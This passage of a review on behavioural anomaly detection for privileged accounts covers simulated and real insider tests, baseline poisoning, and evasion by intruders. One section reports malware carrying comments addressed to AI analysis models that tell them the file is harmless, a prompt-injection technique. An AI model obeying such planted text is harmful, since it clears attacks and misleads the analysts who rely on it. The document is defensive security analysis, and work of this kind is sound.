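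| Sensitivity of the resource | 0.05 | Encryption keys, personal data, billing |
| Country | 0.04 | No access from there in the past 90 days |

An isolation forest also examines the eight features and gives each request an anomaly score, s, between 0 and 1. The total risk score is

R = 100 × (w₁f₁ + … + w₈f₈ + 0.08s),

where f is a feature's value and w its weight. (The factor of 100 puts the published formula on the scale of its thresholds.) Below 50, the session continues. From 50 up to 80, the user has to supply a second authentication factor. At 80 or above, the system restricts the session and raises an alert.

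Pandey and colleagues generated 8,500 records for administrators, developers, ordinary employees and read-only users. Of these, 1,275 represented attacks by someone who had valid credentials and knew that a behavioural detector was in use but not how it worked. Normal activity had a mean risk score of 22.3.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Records | Detected | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
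| Credential theft | Uses stolen keys from abroad, outside working hours | 350 | 92.0% | 81.4 |
| Mimicry | Watches the user for 72 hours, then copies their hours, pace and order of access | 280 | 83.9% | 63.4 |
| Throttled activity | Keeps the request rate within 80% of the user's normal rate | 325 | 96.0% | not given |
| Privilege escalation | Uses an ordinary account to try to reach administrators' resources | 320 | 90.9% | 79.1 |

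The system wouldn't necessarily stop an attack it detects. If the scores for each type of attack follow a bell curve, about 58% of the credential thefts would reach 80 and lead to a restricted session, but only 46% of the privilege escalations and 3% of the mimicry attacks would. Most of the others would only trigger a request for a second factor. That should stop a thief who has only a stolen key, but an insider can supply the second factor.

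The privilege escalation result is the hardest to apply to privileged accounts. Pandey and colleagues attribute it mainly to the jump from ordinary to sensitive resources, but an administrator's account makes no such jump. Their explanation also doesn't fit the weights very well, because a resource's sensitivity can directly add at most five points. The simulated escalations must have looked unusual in other ways too.

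Throttled activity had the highest detection rate, at 96%, which is similarly puzzling. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to changes in pace relative to the user's own baseline, yet these attackers deliberately stayed below that baseline. They may have hidden little besides their pace, in which case the 96% reflects the other features more than the throttling.

### Cold start

All 45 of the missed mimicry attacks fell within the first seven days of a user's baseline. This is the cold start problem. A detector that flags anything more than two standard deviations above normal first has to estimate the standard deviation. If an account's daily number of requests follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate after seven days, and 0.77 to 1.44 times after 21 days. A week also contains only one Monday and may contain no month-end,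 when some administrators do their most unusual work.

This also helps the attacker, because someone who watches a week-old account for 72 hours has seen more than 40% of everything the detector has learned from.

Pandey and colleagues suggest extending the learning period from seven days to 21 and asking for a second factor at a lower risk score during that period. They also suggest applying stricter rules to a new key for its first 14 days and adding a model of the order in which users access resources. They estimate that these changes would reduce the share of mimicry attacks that are missed from 16.1% to below 8%, by catching at least 23 of the 45 missed attacks. They based this estimate on a review of those 45 attacks and didn't test any of the changes.

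Stricter early thresholds would probably increase false alarms among new administrators, whose work is hard to predict while they learn the job. The rule for new keys would not apply to a stolen key that its owner had used for years. A longer learning period gives an intruder who is present from the start more time to shape the baseline. Many organisations now issue privileged credentials for a single session, so the baseline has to be tied to the person or role behind the credential. Otherwise, the detector will have no history to compare each new session against.

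Cold start may not fully explain the misses. In the missed attacks, the intruder connected from the right country through an address with a normal reputation, worked at the user's usual hours and kept to a moderate pace. Those four features carry 61% of the weight. If they add nothing to the score, the other four features and the isolation forest together can add at most 47 points, which is below the threshold of 50. By the published formula, an attacker who matched the user on all four would avoid even the request for a second factor, however old the account was.

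More history might make the four features harder to match, but it would not help against an insider who matches them without trying. The mean score of 63.4 suggests that most of the simulated mimics did not match all four. Pandey and colleagues don't report how many of the 280 attacks took place in the first week, so we can't tell what share of those the detector missed. If 90 did, it missed half of them, and if 200 did, it missed fewer than a quarter.

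### Problems with the percentages

Pandey and colleagues labelled each record safe, medium risk or high risk based on ranges of its risk score, but they don't state the ranges. The test is partly circular because the risk score depends on the eight features and the isolation forest's output, and the forest then has to predict labels based on that score. Pandey and colleagues also tuned the weights to agree with the labels, which creates the same problem.

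It also weakens their finding that address reputation, login time and request rate mattered most to the model's predictions. That finding came from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Those three features also have the largest weights in the score that determined the labels, so the analysis may simply have recovered the scoring formula.

The number of attacks in the results is also puzzling. According to the paper, all the results come from a test set of 1,700 records, or 20% of the data, that the models never saw in training. The split kept the same proportion of attacks in both parts, so the test set should contain about 255 attacks. But the published detection rates cover all 1,275 attacks in the data. Either they include the attacks used for training, or the counts represent something else. If the test set contained a fifth of the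 mimicry attacks, it would have 56, and a miss rate of 16.1% would mean nine misses. With so few cases, the uncertainty range for the miss rate would be roughly 9% to 28%, even if the simulation were perfectly realistic.

The figures for false alarms are also inconsistent. The isolation forest detected 91.2% of attacks, and 94.4% of its alerts were real attacks. In a test set with 255 attacks, that implies a false positive rate of about 1%. The paper reports 6.7%, or 4.1% after some exceptions for legitimate activity. These rates may be higher because they also count requests for a second factor.

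Attacks also made up 15% of the records, and Pandey and colleagues configured the forest for that proportion. Real attacks are far rarer. In the earlier example of an organisation with 70,000 privileged sessions a week and one attack, a false positive rate of 4.1% would produce about 2,870 false alerts a week.

The causes of the false alarms are more useful than the rate, because about half came from the kind of work that privileged accounts do: automated software deployment (31%) and administrators' maintenance outside working hours (21%). International travel caused another 38%. Pandey and colleagues' remedies include separate settings for automated accounts and approved maintenance windows, which carry the same risk as Elastic's exceptions.

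Pandey and colleagues say that their results are indicative, not validated. They suggest CERT as a next step towards testing on real-world data, although CERT is synthetic too.

### From invented logs to real ones

Le and Zincir-Heywood ran the same four detectors on logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, where a red team (security staff who play the attacker) had misused real accounts. This allows a rare comparison between invented and real activity. They also tried replacing each raw number with its percentile among that user's values from the previous seven days, to make changes in behaviour easier to detect. The table shows the share of malicious user-days found when analysts can examine 5% of all user-days.

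| Detector | CERT 4.2, raw numbers | CERT 4.2, percentiles | Los Alamos, raw numbers | Los Alamos, percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 26% | 36% | 54% | 45% |
| Isolation forest | 14% | 24% | 55% | 26% |
| LODA | 15% | 32% | 45% | 19% |
| LOF | 7% | 36% | 15% | 10% |

Using percentiles instead of raw numbers improved every detector's results on CERT, which simulates a company, but worsened them on the real data from Los Alamos. The isolation forest was the weakest of the four detectors on CERT with percentiles, yet marginally the best on Los Alamos with raw numbers. A team that chose its method using CERT alone would therefore have chosen badly for Los Alamos. The difference between simulated and real data may not be the only reason for these results, because the datasets also differ in their features and types of attack.

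Simulation is more dependable for finding out how a detector works and where it fails first than for estimating how often it will catch intruders or flag honest administrators. A researcher can remove one source of evidence and run the test again, as in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, where removing email barely changed the F1 score for identifying CERT's insiders (from 0.675 to 0.671). A researcher can also repeat the same attack on accounts that are one week, one month and one year old, which no company could do with the few intrusions it has suffered. But detection and false-alarm rates depend on how intruders and administrators actually behave, and in a simulation the designer decides that behaviour.

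## Google's test of a detector on its own staff

Google has monitored its employees with a detector called Facade since 2018, and has tested it by asking some of them to act as malicious insiders. The ordinary activity in this test was real, so the researchers did not have to assume how regularly honest people behave. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and the test, and a revised version (2026) sets out the system's limits. Most of the volunteers were software engineers using their own accounts, so the results apply more to employees with wide access to internal information than to people who administer servers.

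### Comparing a person with a document's other readers

Facade looks for people who use their authorised access in ways that don't fit their job. They may be rogue employees, or outsiders with an employee's stolen credentials. It scores every access to a document, database table or internal web service separately, because stealing a single chip design can do great harm without an unusual volume of activity.

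For each access, Facade builds one description of the person and another of the resource. It describes the person mainly by the colleagues who attend the same meetings, exchange code reviews with them, share their manager or belong to the same cost centre. It describes the resource by who has used it before, giving more weight to frequent users. It ignores a document's contents and whether the person viewed or shared it.

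Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two lists. Suppose a group of designers has been reading the plan for a new phone. Another designer who works with them gets a low score for opening it, because that designer's colleagues and the plan's readers are mostly the same people. An advertising engineer who has never worked with any of them gets a high score, even for opening the plan once.

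Describing people by their colleagues also helps with cold start and concept drift. A new employee has a manager and a cost centre from the first day, and Google updates everyone's description daily, so Facade can adjust to a change of team without retraining. Because Facade doesn't need months of history from the account it is assessing, an attacker who controls that account has less data to manipulate.

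### Training without examples of attacks

Companies have few recorded insider attacks, and the next one may look nothing like them. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train Facade to distinguish real accesses from artificial mismatches. Suppose the log contains a payroll clerk opening a salary table and a designer opening a phone plan. They treat both accesses as normal, then create two artificial anomalies by pairing the clerk with the phone plan and the designer with the salary table. Google's training data contains about ten billion real accesses from one year, and they draw ten mismatches for each.

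Some mismatches are perfectly plausible. If two designers on the same team swap documents, training labels the result an anomaly although either might have opened the other's document. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such errors don't affect the ranking. For an action a and a person's context c, an ideal model ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c)) = P(a | c) / P(a).

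An access is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose the salary table accounts for one in 1,000 accesses across the company, one in ten by payroll staff and one in 100,000 by designers. Its lift is 100 for payroll staff and 0.01 for designers. A form that accounts for one in a million accesses, both by designers and across the company, has a lift of 1 for designers, so a designer's access to it isn't suspicious just because it is rare.

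The proof deals with a simplified model, but an experiment supports it. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately labelled real accesses as anomalies until they made up 5% of the artificial anomalies, and detection seemed to improve slightly.

### Fifteen volunteers among 100,000 employees

Fifteen full-time employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. They worked in groups of up to four, and each group pursued one of four targets: the finances and ranking algorithms of a media-sharing platform, plans for a hardware product, unpublished AI research, or undisclosed security flaws. The organisers didn't tell them which documents to look for or how to find them. The volunteers used their existing access, took nothing out of the company and reported afterwards what they had done. Investigators used these reports to identify 980 attack events in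 Facade's records, leaving out ambiguous events and the volunteers' ordinary work.

| What the volunteers accessed | Hardware product | AI research | Security research | Media-sharing platform | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 123 | 60 | 54 | 21 | 258 |
| Database tables | 8 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 36 |
| Web and program requests | 176 | 260 | 123 | 127 | 686 |
| All types | 307 | 325 | 180 | 168 | 980 |

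Facade had to find these events among the activity of more than 100,000 full-time employees, as well as temporary staff and contractors. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it on a year of data that ended 90 days before the exercise. They assumed that analysts would examine the highest-scoring events and recognise any attack among them.

Analysts who examined one event in 100,000 would find four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product. If they examined one in 10,000, they would find almost 10% of the hardware attack events and detect attacks on three of the four targets. The most suspicious attack event ranked in the top 0.0003% of all events.

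Detecting one such event may be enough, because it would start an investigation that could uncover the others. But at ten billion events a year, even at the stricter rate, analysts would have to examine about 270 events a day, or 3,800 over the two weeks, to find those four. At the looser rate, they would have to examine about 2,700 a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

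Facade therefore also ranks people. It groups similar actions from each person's past seven days and adds up the highest score from each group, so opening fifty similar documents doesn't count fifty times. Because Facade adds these scores instead of averaging them, harmless activity does little to hide an attack. This makes its ranking harder to dilute than the graph summaries that Goyal and colleagues attacked, though Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that extra actions can lower the total in some cases.

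With ten investigations a day, analysts would find three or four of the fifteen attackers. Averaging or adding up the scores instead would require orders of magnitude more investigations for similar results. Ten people a day is about 0.01% of the workforce, and 140 randomly chosen employees would probably include none of the fifteen, so Facade's ranking is very informative even though it missed most of the attackers. With so few attackers in the test, the true detection rate for attackers like these could plausibly be between about 7% and 50%.

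The instructions also suited the detector, because volunteers had to look outside their normal area of work, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to detect. The paper mentions no instruction to imitate colleagues or avoid detection, and an insider who did either might be harder to find.

Facade also worked less well on web and program requests, which made up 70% of the attack events, than on documents and database tables. At the looser rate, it found none of the attack requests without an additional filter that removes common, probably harmless events. This is a concern for privileged accounts because much of an administrator's work consists of such requests or typed commands. Facade records who has used each resource, so it needs a stable identifier for each one. Kantchelian and colleagues say that finding such an identifier for typed commands is still an open question.

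### Copying the attack into the training data

Facade treats every past access as normal during training, including accesses by undetected attackers. To test how much this matters, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the events from the exercise into the training data, labelled them normal and repeated the test. The table adds the approximate amount of poisoned data, calculated from 980 events and ten billion training records.

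| Copies of each attack event | Poisoned records | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | up to 3,920 | up to 0.00004% | Analysts can still detect the attack by examining 1 event in 100,000 |
| Up to 16 | up to 15,680 | up to 0.00016% | Analysts can still detect it by examining 1 in 10,000 |
| 256 or more | at least 250,880 | at least 0.0025% | Detection is worse than random |

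Worse than random means that analysts would find the attack events sooner by checking events in random order. The model has learned to associate these people with these resources, so it ranks the attack as more normal than ordinary work.

An attacker's share of 0.0025% would hardly move the baseline in the averaging detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed. But Facade learns which groups of people use which resources, and most of the ten billion records are irrelevant to who reads a phone plan. The attacker's share of the relevant records probably matters much more than their share of all the records.

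Another experiment supports this explanation. Kantchelian and colleagues labelled random mismatches as normal, as if the logs had attributed some accesses to the wrong people. Facade still found some attack events at the stricter rate when these errors made up less than 1% of the normal examples, though its performance declined as the errors increased. Since 1% of ten billion records is 100 million, random errors do far less damage than repeated copies of an attack.

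The poisoning test is a worst case in one respect, because it plants the exact future attack, with the same people and the same resources. A real insider would have to read a secret plan to plant a record of reading it. Facade scores that first access before the poisoning can take effect, and an insider who is not caught may have no need to read the plan again.

In another respect the test is mild, because nobody chose the poisoned records to do the most damage or moved gradually from ordinary work towards the target. An insider might begin with documents that close colleagues sometimes read, then open ones slightly less related to the job each time the model retrains. Kantchelian and colleagues didn't test such a slow-drift attack, so treating four or sixteen copies as a safe limit would be a mistake.

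Facade stores at most one access by the same person to the same resource in each two-hour period, which slows down simple repetition. Opening a document throughout an eight-hour day adds about four records, so an insider would need four working days to produce 16 copies and 64 to produce 256. These are rough figures for a single document, whereas the test copied all 980 events at once, and related events may have reinforced one another.

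### A model that still worked after a year

Kantchelian and colleagues compared models whose training data ended 0, 90, 180 and 365 days before the exercise. The newer models did slightly better when analysts examined between one event in 10,000 and one in 1,000. When analysts examined a smaller share, the year-old model did about as well as the others, even though Google's teams and projects change constantly. Training each version five times reduced the effect of chance differences in training, but the comparison still depends on one exercise and, at the smallest shares, on a handful of attack events.

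If a model stays useful for a year, its owners don't have to retrain it every night, and an intruder who arrives after training can't influence it until it is next retrained. The owners also have time to remove the activity of accounts since found to be compromised, and to check the new model against the old one. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes another Google detector, which instead keeps learning from analysts' verdicts on its alerts. Human review makes it harder to poison that detector through unexamined activity, but a verdict that wrongly clears an attack could teach it to treat similar attacks as harmless.

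Facade's descriptions of people and resources keep changing even if the model is retrained less often. If hardware designers have opened a plan nine times and an intruder then opens it three times, the intruder accounts for a quarter of the plan's history. If the designers had opened it 997 times, the intruder would account for only 0.3%. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated access lowers the anomaly score, although the first access still scores highly. Resources with few users, such as the control panel for a payroll server, are probably the easiest to influence.

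These updates probably also explain why the old model still worked so well. It had learned how groups of colleagues relate to the things they use, and the daily updates kept its information about who those colleagues were current. A detector that stores an administrator's average number of commands gets no comparable update when the administrator's job changes, so its owners shouldn't assume that it will still work after a year.

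### Where peer context fails

An insider can change Facade's record of who their colleagues are, for example by arranging meetings with the hardware team or reviewing its code. A large meeting would achieve little, because Facade gives a meeting less weight the more people attend it. Small meetings count for more, but Kantchelian and colleagues argue that unusual invitations and code reviews would attract attention. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. Administrators of the calendar or personnel system might be able to avoid that attention by altering the records directly.

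Facade's main limitation, according to Kantchelian and colleagues, is that it can't detect malicious actions that look the same as a person's everyday work. A rogue employee who takes sensitive files directly related to their job has the expected colleagues and opens the expected documents, so Google relies on other defences against this. A database administrator who steals customer records poses the same problem.

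The way an insider takes data out may not look unusual either. MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion* describes a study of more than 150 employees on a corporate network. Some pretended to steal data for a competitor, while others sent material to a customer for legitimate reasons. Many of their techniques were unusual, but the rest of the workforce used some of them every day.

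Peer context also assumes that the account belongs to a person with colleagues. Service accounts and AI agents don't attend meetings or have managers, and Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how to describe them. Accounts that run the same backup program on different servers might form a natural peer group, but many service accounts do a job that no other account does.

Google has published Facade's code (Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo, 2025, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*), but not its trained model or data. An attacker can therefore study how Facade works but would still have to guess how it scores a particular employee.

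### Tests in other organisations

Tests elsewhere disagree about whether comparing users with their peers helps. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested a collection of detectors on the activity of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. A red team led by CERT added simulated attacks to the records of real users. Comparing each day with the same user's other days worked better than comparing it with the activity of the user's group or of everyone. In the best case, malicious user-days were 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked user-days as in the data overall, which works out at two or three of the 50.

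The results may differ from Google's because the detectors measured different things. Senator and colleagues mostly counted activities, such as emails with attachments or files copied to removable drives, and people's habits vary greatly even within a team. Facade tracks which resources people use, and teammates have more of those in common. The 2013 results also covered only two months of data, which left little time for a patient insider to shape a user's history.

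Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, tested ELICIT, a system that compared users with their own past behaviour, their peers and their social networks. Members of a red team used their own accounts on a company's internal network to collect information outside their duties. Two of them played a privileged role, that of a system administrator gathering financial reports. ELICIT flagged one of the two on that person's only day of activity. It missed the other on the first day, which involved relatively few events, but flagged that person on the next two active days.

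ELICIT flagged the insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active. It also flagged an average of 23 other users a day, or 1.5% of those active. At that rate, Google would have to investigate about 1,500 people a day instead of ten, so ELICIT's higher detection rate doesn't make it the better system. Staff in non-technical administrative roles made up 10% of users but caused 39% of the false alarms, because their work was heavy and crossed departments, as server administrators' work often does.

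Two of ELICIT's three missed days involved a software repository for which it had no detectors. Maloof and Stephens also excluded two of the eight attacks because a mistake in a user's web settings had routed the traffic around their sensors. Peer context cannot help detect activity that the system does not monitor.

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that links logins into paths across the machines of Dropbox, a cloud storage company. It looks for someone who switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that their own credentials couldn't access. In a test, Dropbox's red team started from an employee's laptop, stole a system administrator's credentials from a server and used them to enter a machine that manages the network's accounts. The detector ranked this path as the most suspicious of the day.

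Ho and colleagues also added 326 simulated attacks to 13 months of real logins. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, with about nine false alarms a day. The stealthiest simulated attackers followed only routes that legitimate users had taken before, and used credentials only where their owners had recently been active. Hopper still detected 38 of these 41 attacks. An earlier detector that looked for unusual logins, without the rule about switching credentials, raised almost eight times as many false alarms to find the same number of attacks. However, administrators who misuse their own accounts don't need to switch credentials, so Hopper's rule doesn't cover them.

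Ordinary administration caused many of Hopper's false alarms. Administrators running a script to set up laptops for new owners caused 41.5% of the false alarms from its rule for clear credential switches. Ho and colleagues suggest ignoring switches between two administrators' accounts, because the second account usually adds little access. But in a company where administrators control different systems, that exception could hide a serious theft.

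Hopper also leaves out about 30 automated login routes that the security team had approved. These accounted for more than 16 million of the 19.5 million logins left after earlier filtering. Ho and colleagues found that the service accounts on these routes had few privileges and performed routine tasks such as synchronising files. If a company approved a similar exception for a powerful service account, Hopper would not examine the logins of an intruder who used that account on its usual route.

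## Reports from real intrusions and security teams

Intruders have stayed inside organisations for years by using valid accounts and ordinary administrative tools. It is much less clear whether they did so by defeating a detector that had learned how those accounts normally behave, because incident reports reconstruct what an intruder did but seldom show how well the detection software performed.

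### Years of access through valid accounts

In February 2024, the US and allied governments issued a joint advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the copy published by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes intruders who relied on valid accounts and on "living off the land", which means using tools already on a victim's computers. US agencies had seen signs that the group kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

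Volt Typhoon studied each organisation before breaking in and adapted its methods to what it learned. According to passages quoted in TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*, the group returned to the same organisations over several years and kept its stolen accounts up to date by repeatedly stealing domain credentials, the login details for accounts across a whole network. Changing every password would therefore have shut the group out only until it stole the new ones.

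*PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection*, which ASD's ACSC republished from an earlier advisory, lists commands the intruders typed and warns that some also occur in harmless work. The agencies advised defenders to judge each match by what they knew of the system and its baseline behaviour. The US Transportation Security Administration's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) recommends behaviour analytics and anomaly detection, along with active searches for intruders. This is expert advice, not a measurement of how well such detectors work. CISA, the US cyber security agency, used information from government and industry partners to find and remove some of the intrusions, so at least some discoveries drew on more than the victim's own logs.

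A five-year intrusion is about ten times as long as the longest look-back window in Microsoft Sentinel, so every record in the window could date from after the break-in. But an intruder doesn't necessarily use the account much. Suppose the intruder signs in once a month and the account's owner has 420 sessions a month. The intruder then contributes about 0.24% of the data, which barely moves the baseline. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, the expected shift is at most 0.0024 radii, however long the intrusion lasts. Signing in so rarely also gives the detector only 60 sessions to catch in five years.

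### Looking ordinary and evading a detector

Reports of stealthy intrusions can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The intruder looked ordinary | Logs in which the accounts, tools or working hours match legitimate use |
| The intruder evaded a learning detector | Proof that a detector was running, received the relevant logs and scored the intrusion as normal |
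| The intruder changed what the detector had learned | Scores or copies of the model from before and after, showing that the intruder's earlier activity made a later action look more normal |

The Volt Typhoon advisories are good evidence that the intruders' activity looked ordinary. The length of the intrusions doesn't by itself show that the intruders evaded a machine-learning detector, because a victim may not have had one or may have ignored its alerts.

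Analysts may ignore alerts that seem minor. In September 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a set of company infections that looked too minor for analysts to investigate. A closer look revealed a criminal service that infected computers for other criminals and had escaped attention for at least two years. The service mainly targeted young gamers, not administrators, but analysts also have to decide whether to investigate when a privileged account triggers a low-severity alert.

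Orange Cyberdefense's *Smoking Out an Affiliate* describes intrusions at three European organisations, including one that ended in ransomware in 2026. The intrusions began with online advertisements for fake installers of RVTools and Remote Desktop Manager. Administrators use these tools to manage servers, so the people who downloaded the installers were likely to hold privileged accounts. In the ransomware case, the attackers used two commercial employee-monitoring products to blend in, as well as ordinary programs for remote access and file management.

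An intruder could also use employee-monitoring software to learn how the victim works. In Pandey and colleagues' cloud experiment, simulated mimics needed 72 hours of observation to copy a user's habits. Orange Cyberdefense's account doesn't establish that these attackers copied anyone's habits. Their tools could also have exposed them, because a monitoring product that the company had never bought would be new to the whole organisation, however common it was elsewhere.

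Unit 42 found that another group had been attacking a critical infrastructure organisation in Southeast Asia for several months, and a month later found the same group in two state-owned energy organisations in the same country. Unit 42 observed the attackers running built-in commands to identify the network's domain administrators and sending the results directly to an outside address. They also disguised many of their tools as legitimate software. Listing the administrators is normal for someone who manages accounts, so a detector that saw only the command would miss the clearer sign of an attack, which was sending the list to an unfamiliar address.

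### No documented case of a retrained baseline

There appears to be no public report of an intruder who changed a privileged account's learned baseline and then used the change to hide an attack. Attackers have poisoned other machine-learning systems, and InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* reviews real incidents. But a poisoned spam filter, for example, is weak evidence of how often intruders manage the same with an administrator's baseline.

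Deliberate manipulation of a detector's baseline would be hard to document even if it happened. Investigators would need the detector's scores or training data from before the intruder arrived, and a system that rebuilds its baseline from a moving window may not keep either. They would also have to rule out ordinary concept drift. An intruder who used an account for months might also shift the baseline without knowing that a detector was learning from the activity.

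We also can't estimate from published cases how often evasion succeeds, because intrusions that nobody finds don't get reported. For example, detectors might stop 90 of 100 intrusions on the first day, while investigators find eight more after several months and two stay hidden. If only the eight late discoveries lead to public reports, the detectors will look useless. The same eight reports would appear if the detectors had stopped only ten intrusions and 82 had stayed hidden.

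Even when researchers find an intrusion, they may see only part of it. Bitdefender's *Curly Comrades* describes attackers who sent their traffic through hijacked legitimate websites to get past defences that allow familiar addresses. Bitdefender's researchers thought it very likely that they had found only a small part of this network of sites. A count of the methods in published cases will therefore over-represent those that leave recognisable traces.

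### Camouflage in KUKURAT

KUKURAT shows that malware developers have built tools for producing ordinary-looking activity. It is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control someone else's computer. *QUIC and Covert* (Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 report of 16 November, describes it as part of a spying campaign against governments in Southeast Asia.

Intruders had deployed the program KUKURAT in government networks by March 2026, according to *Who Generated the Baseline Your Detector Trusts?* (Wes, 2026), an analysis of Unit 42's findings published in the security newsletter AlphaHunt. Alongside its other work, KUKURAT can make ordinary-looking web requests, handle temporary files and perform operations on the Windows registry, the database of settings for Windows and its programs. Some of the registry operations imitate what the Chrome browser does when it recovers from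 a crash.

The effect on a detector probably depends on whether it records which program performed each operation. If it only counts registry operations across the whole computer, it adds Chrome's and KUKURAT's together. If it links each operation to a program, it can detect that something other than Chrome is performing Chrome's crash recovery. As Wes points out, this otherwise familiar activity then needs an explanation. The laboratory results for ProvAgent, which learns how each named program behaves, rest on the same idea.

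KUKURAT can camouflage its activity, but the evidence does not show that the intruders used this feature. It was turned off in the default settings that Unit 42 showed. To establish that an intruder turned it on, investigators would need the settings from that intrusion and logged events traceable to the malware.

Wes also found no published comparison of a detector's performance with and without the camouflage. The extra activity might hide an intrusion, make no difference or provide another clue. Replaying the same incident with and without it could help show which. Until someone runs such a test, Wes recommends letting a low anomaly score reduce suspicion only if the detector received the necessary evidence and low scores have been informative in comparable cases.

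The evidence also does not show that anyone used KUKURAT to retrain a detector. Its camouflage might not suit that purpose, because a faithful copy of routine browser activity would lie near the middle of what a detector like Kloft and Laskov's accepts, not at the edge, and would barely move the mean. But if a detector learns total volumes, weeks of added activity could raise the level it treats as normal and leave more room for an attack.

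The camouflage would also have little effect on a detector that uses only a password vault's event log, because that log doesn't record the imitation of Chrome.

### Text written for AI analysts

Attackers have also started writing messages for the language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice through four malware families. Talos collected 84 samples between January 2025 and July 2026.

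An analyst's software extracts the text from a file and gives it to a language model along with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. If the text includes a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of treating it as part of the file. This attack depends on the model reading the file's contents, whereas conventional malware tricks such as encryption try to stop an analyst from reading them.

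The first example that Talos identified was FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, claims that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The script contains no such code, and the comment does not affect how the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found exactly the same two-line comment in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers, which suggests that the technique spreads easily because the text is so simple to copy.

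It doesn't work very reliably. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the model's answer in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so even these failed about two times in three. But that could still be worthwhile for an attacker, because adding the text costs almost nothing. If a detector flagged 90% of attacks and a language model then wrongly cleared 35% of those, only about 59% would reach a human analyst. (This is an illustration, since Talos tested the analysis of malware and not alerts about accounts.)

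Fetterman notes that the text has to be readable for the attack to work, so defenders can always search for it. A script is more suspicious if its comments include an instruction to AI systems not to analyse it. Fetterman proposes building analysis software that treats any text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

The same weakness could affect models that read logs or alerts. An intruder with a privileged account can choose file names and write script comments and descriptions of scheduled tasks, and some of this text may reach the model that investigates an alert. The text could do harm after detection, when a model summarises the alert or decides whether to close it, but it wouldn't change the score from a detector that only counts commands, such as an isolation forest. The stage after detection matters more as systems like ProvAgent rely on AI agents to sort through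 many false alarms.

### Service accounts and AI agents

A service account is often easier to model than a person because it repeats the same job, but only until someone changes the software. Suppose a new version of a backup program reads two more databases and sends its files to a new server. All three actions are harmless but new for the account. If the company releases a version every week, the two to three months of history that Elastic recommends will cover roughly nine to thirteen versions, and the baseline may not describe the current version well. A record of the release could explain the change if it lists what the new version should access.

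AI agents can change their behaviour with every task. The same agent might visit 200 servers on Monday to check security certificates and only one on Tuesday to correct a web page. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report for the news site Help Net Security, explains that an agent may choose steps its user never specified, or open a system the user doesn't work with directly. To judge whether this is normal, a security team may need to know what the user asked for and whose permissions the agent used.

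Some agents also exist too briefly to have a history. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic from such an agent but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. This is an extreme form of cold start. As with credentials issued for a single session, the baseline has to describe something that outlasts the agent, such as the type of task.

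Linking an agent to a person creates another problem if the logs show only the person's name. An administrator whose agent queries 300 servers every night will soon have a baseline in which 300 servers is normal. An attacker who steals that account would have much more room to work unnoticed, and would not need to poison the baseline because the administrator's legitimate use of the agent has already widened it.

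Security teams disagree about how well they cope. Pogorelec reports on a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software.

| Answer in Abnormal AI's survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation relies on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree | more than 81% |
| It maintains baselines for user sign-ins and authentication | 76.2% |
| It maintains baselines for service accounts | about half |
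| It maintains baselines for AI agents | about half |
| It is better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people | about 72% |
| It is not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents | nearly half |
| It is very or extremely effective at this | about 40% |
| AI agents are its largest planned investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years | 43% |

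Most respondents felt better prepared for non-human accounts than for people, yet many more had baselines for people's sign-ins than for service accounts or agents. They may rely on fixed rules for machines, such as a list of servers an account may contact, or they may be overconfident. The answers about effectiveness are also unusually divided, with only around one respondent in ten choosing anything between the two extremes. Only about half the organisations had baselines for agents, so "not at all effective" may often mean that the organisation hasn't built any. None of these figures measures how many attacks the organisations detected.

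### Alerts that AI tools cause

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses about 16.9 million alerts from companies' security operations centres. The use of AI tools and agents caused about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, a compound average of 67% a month.

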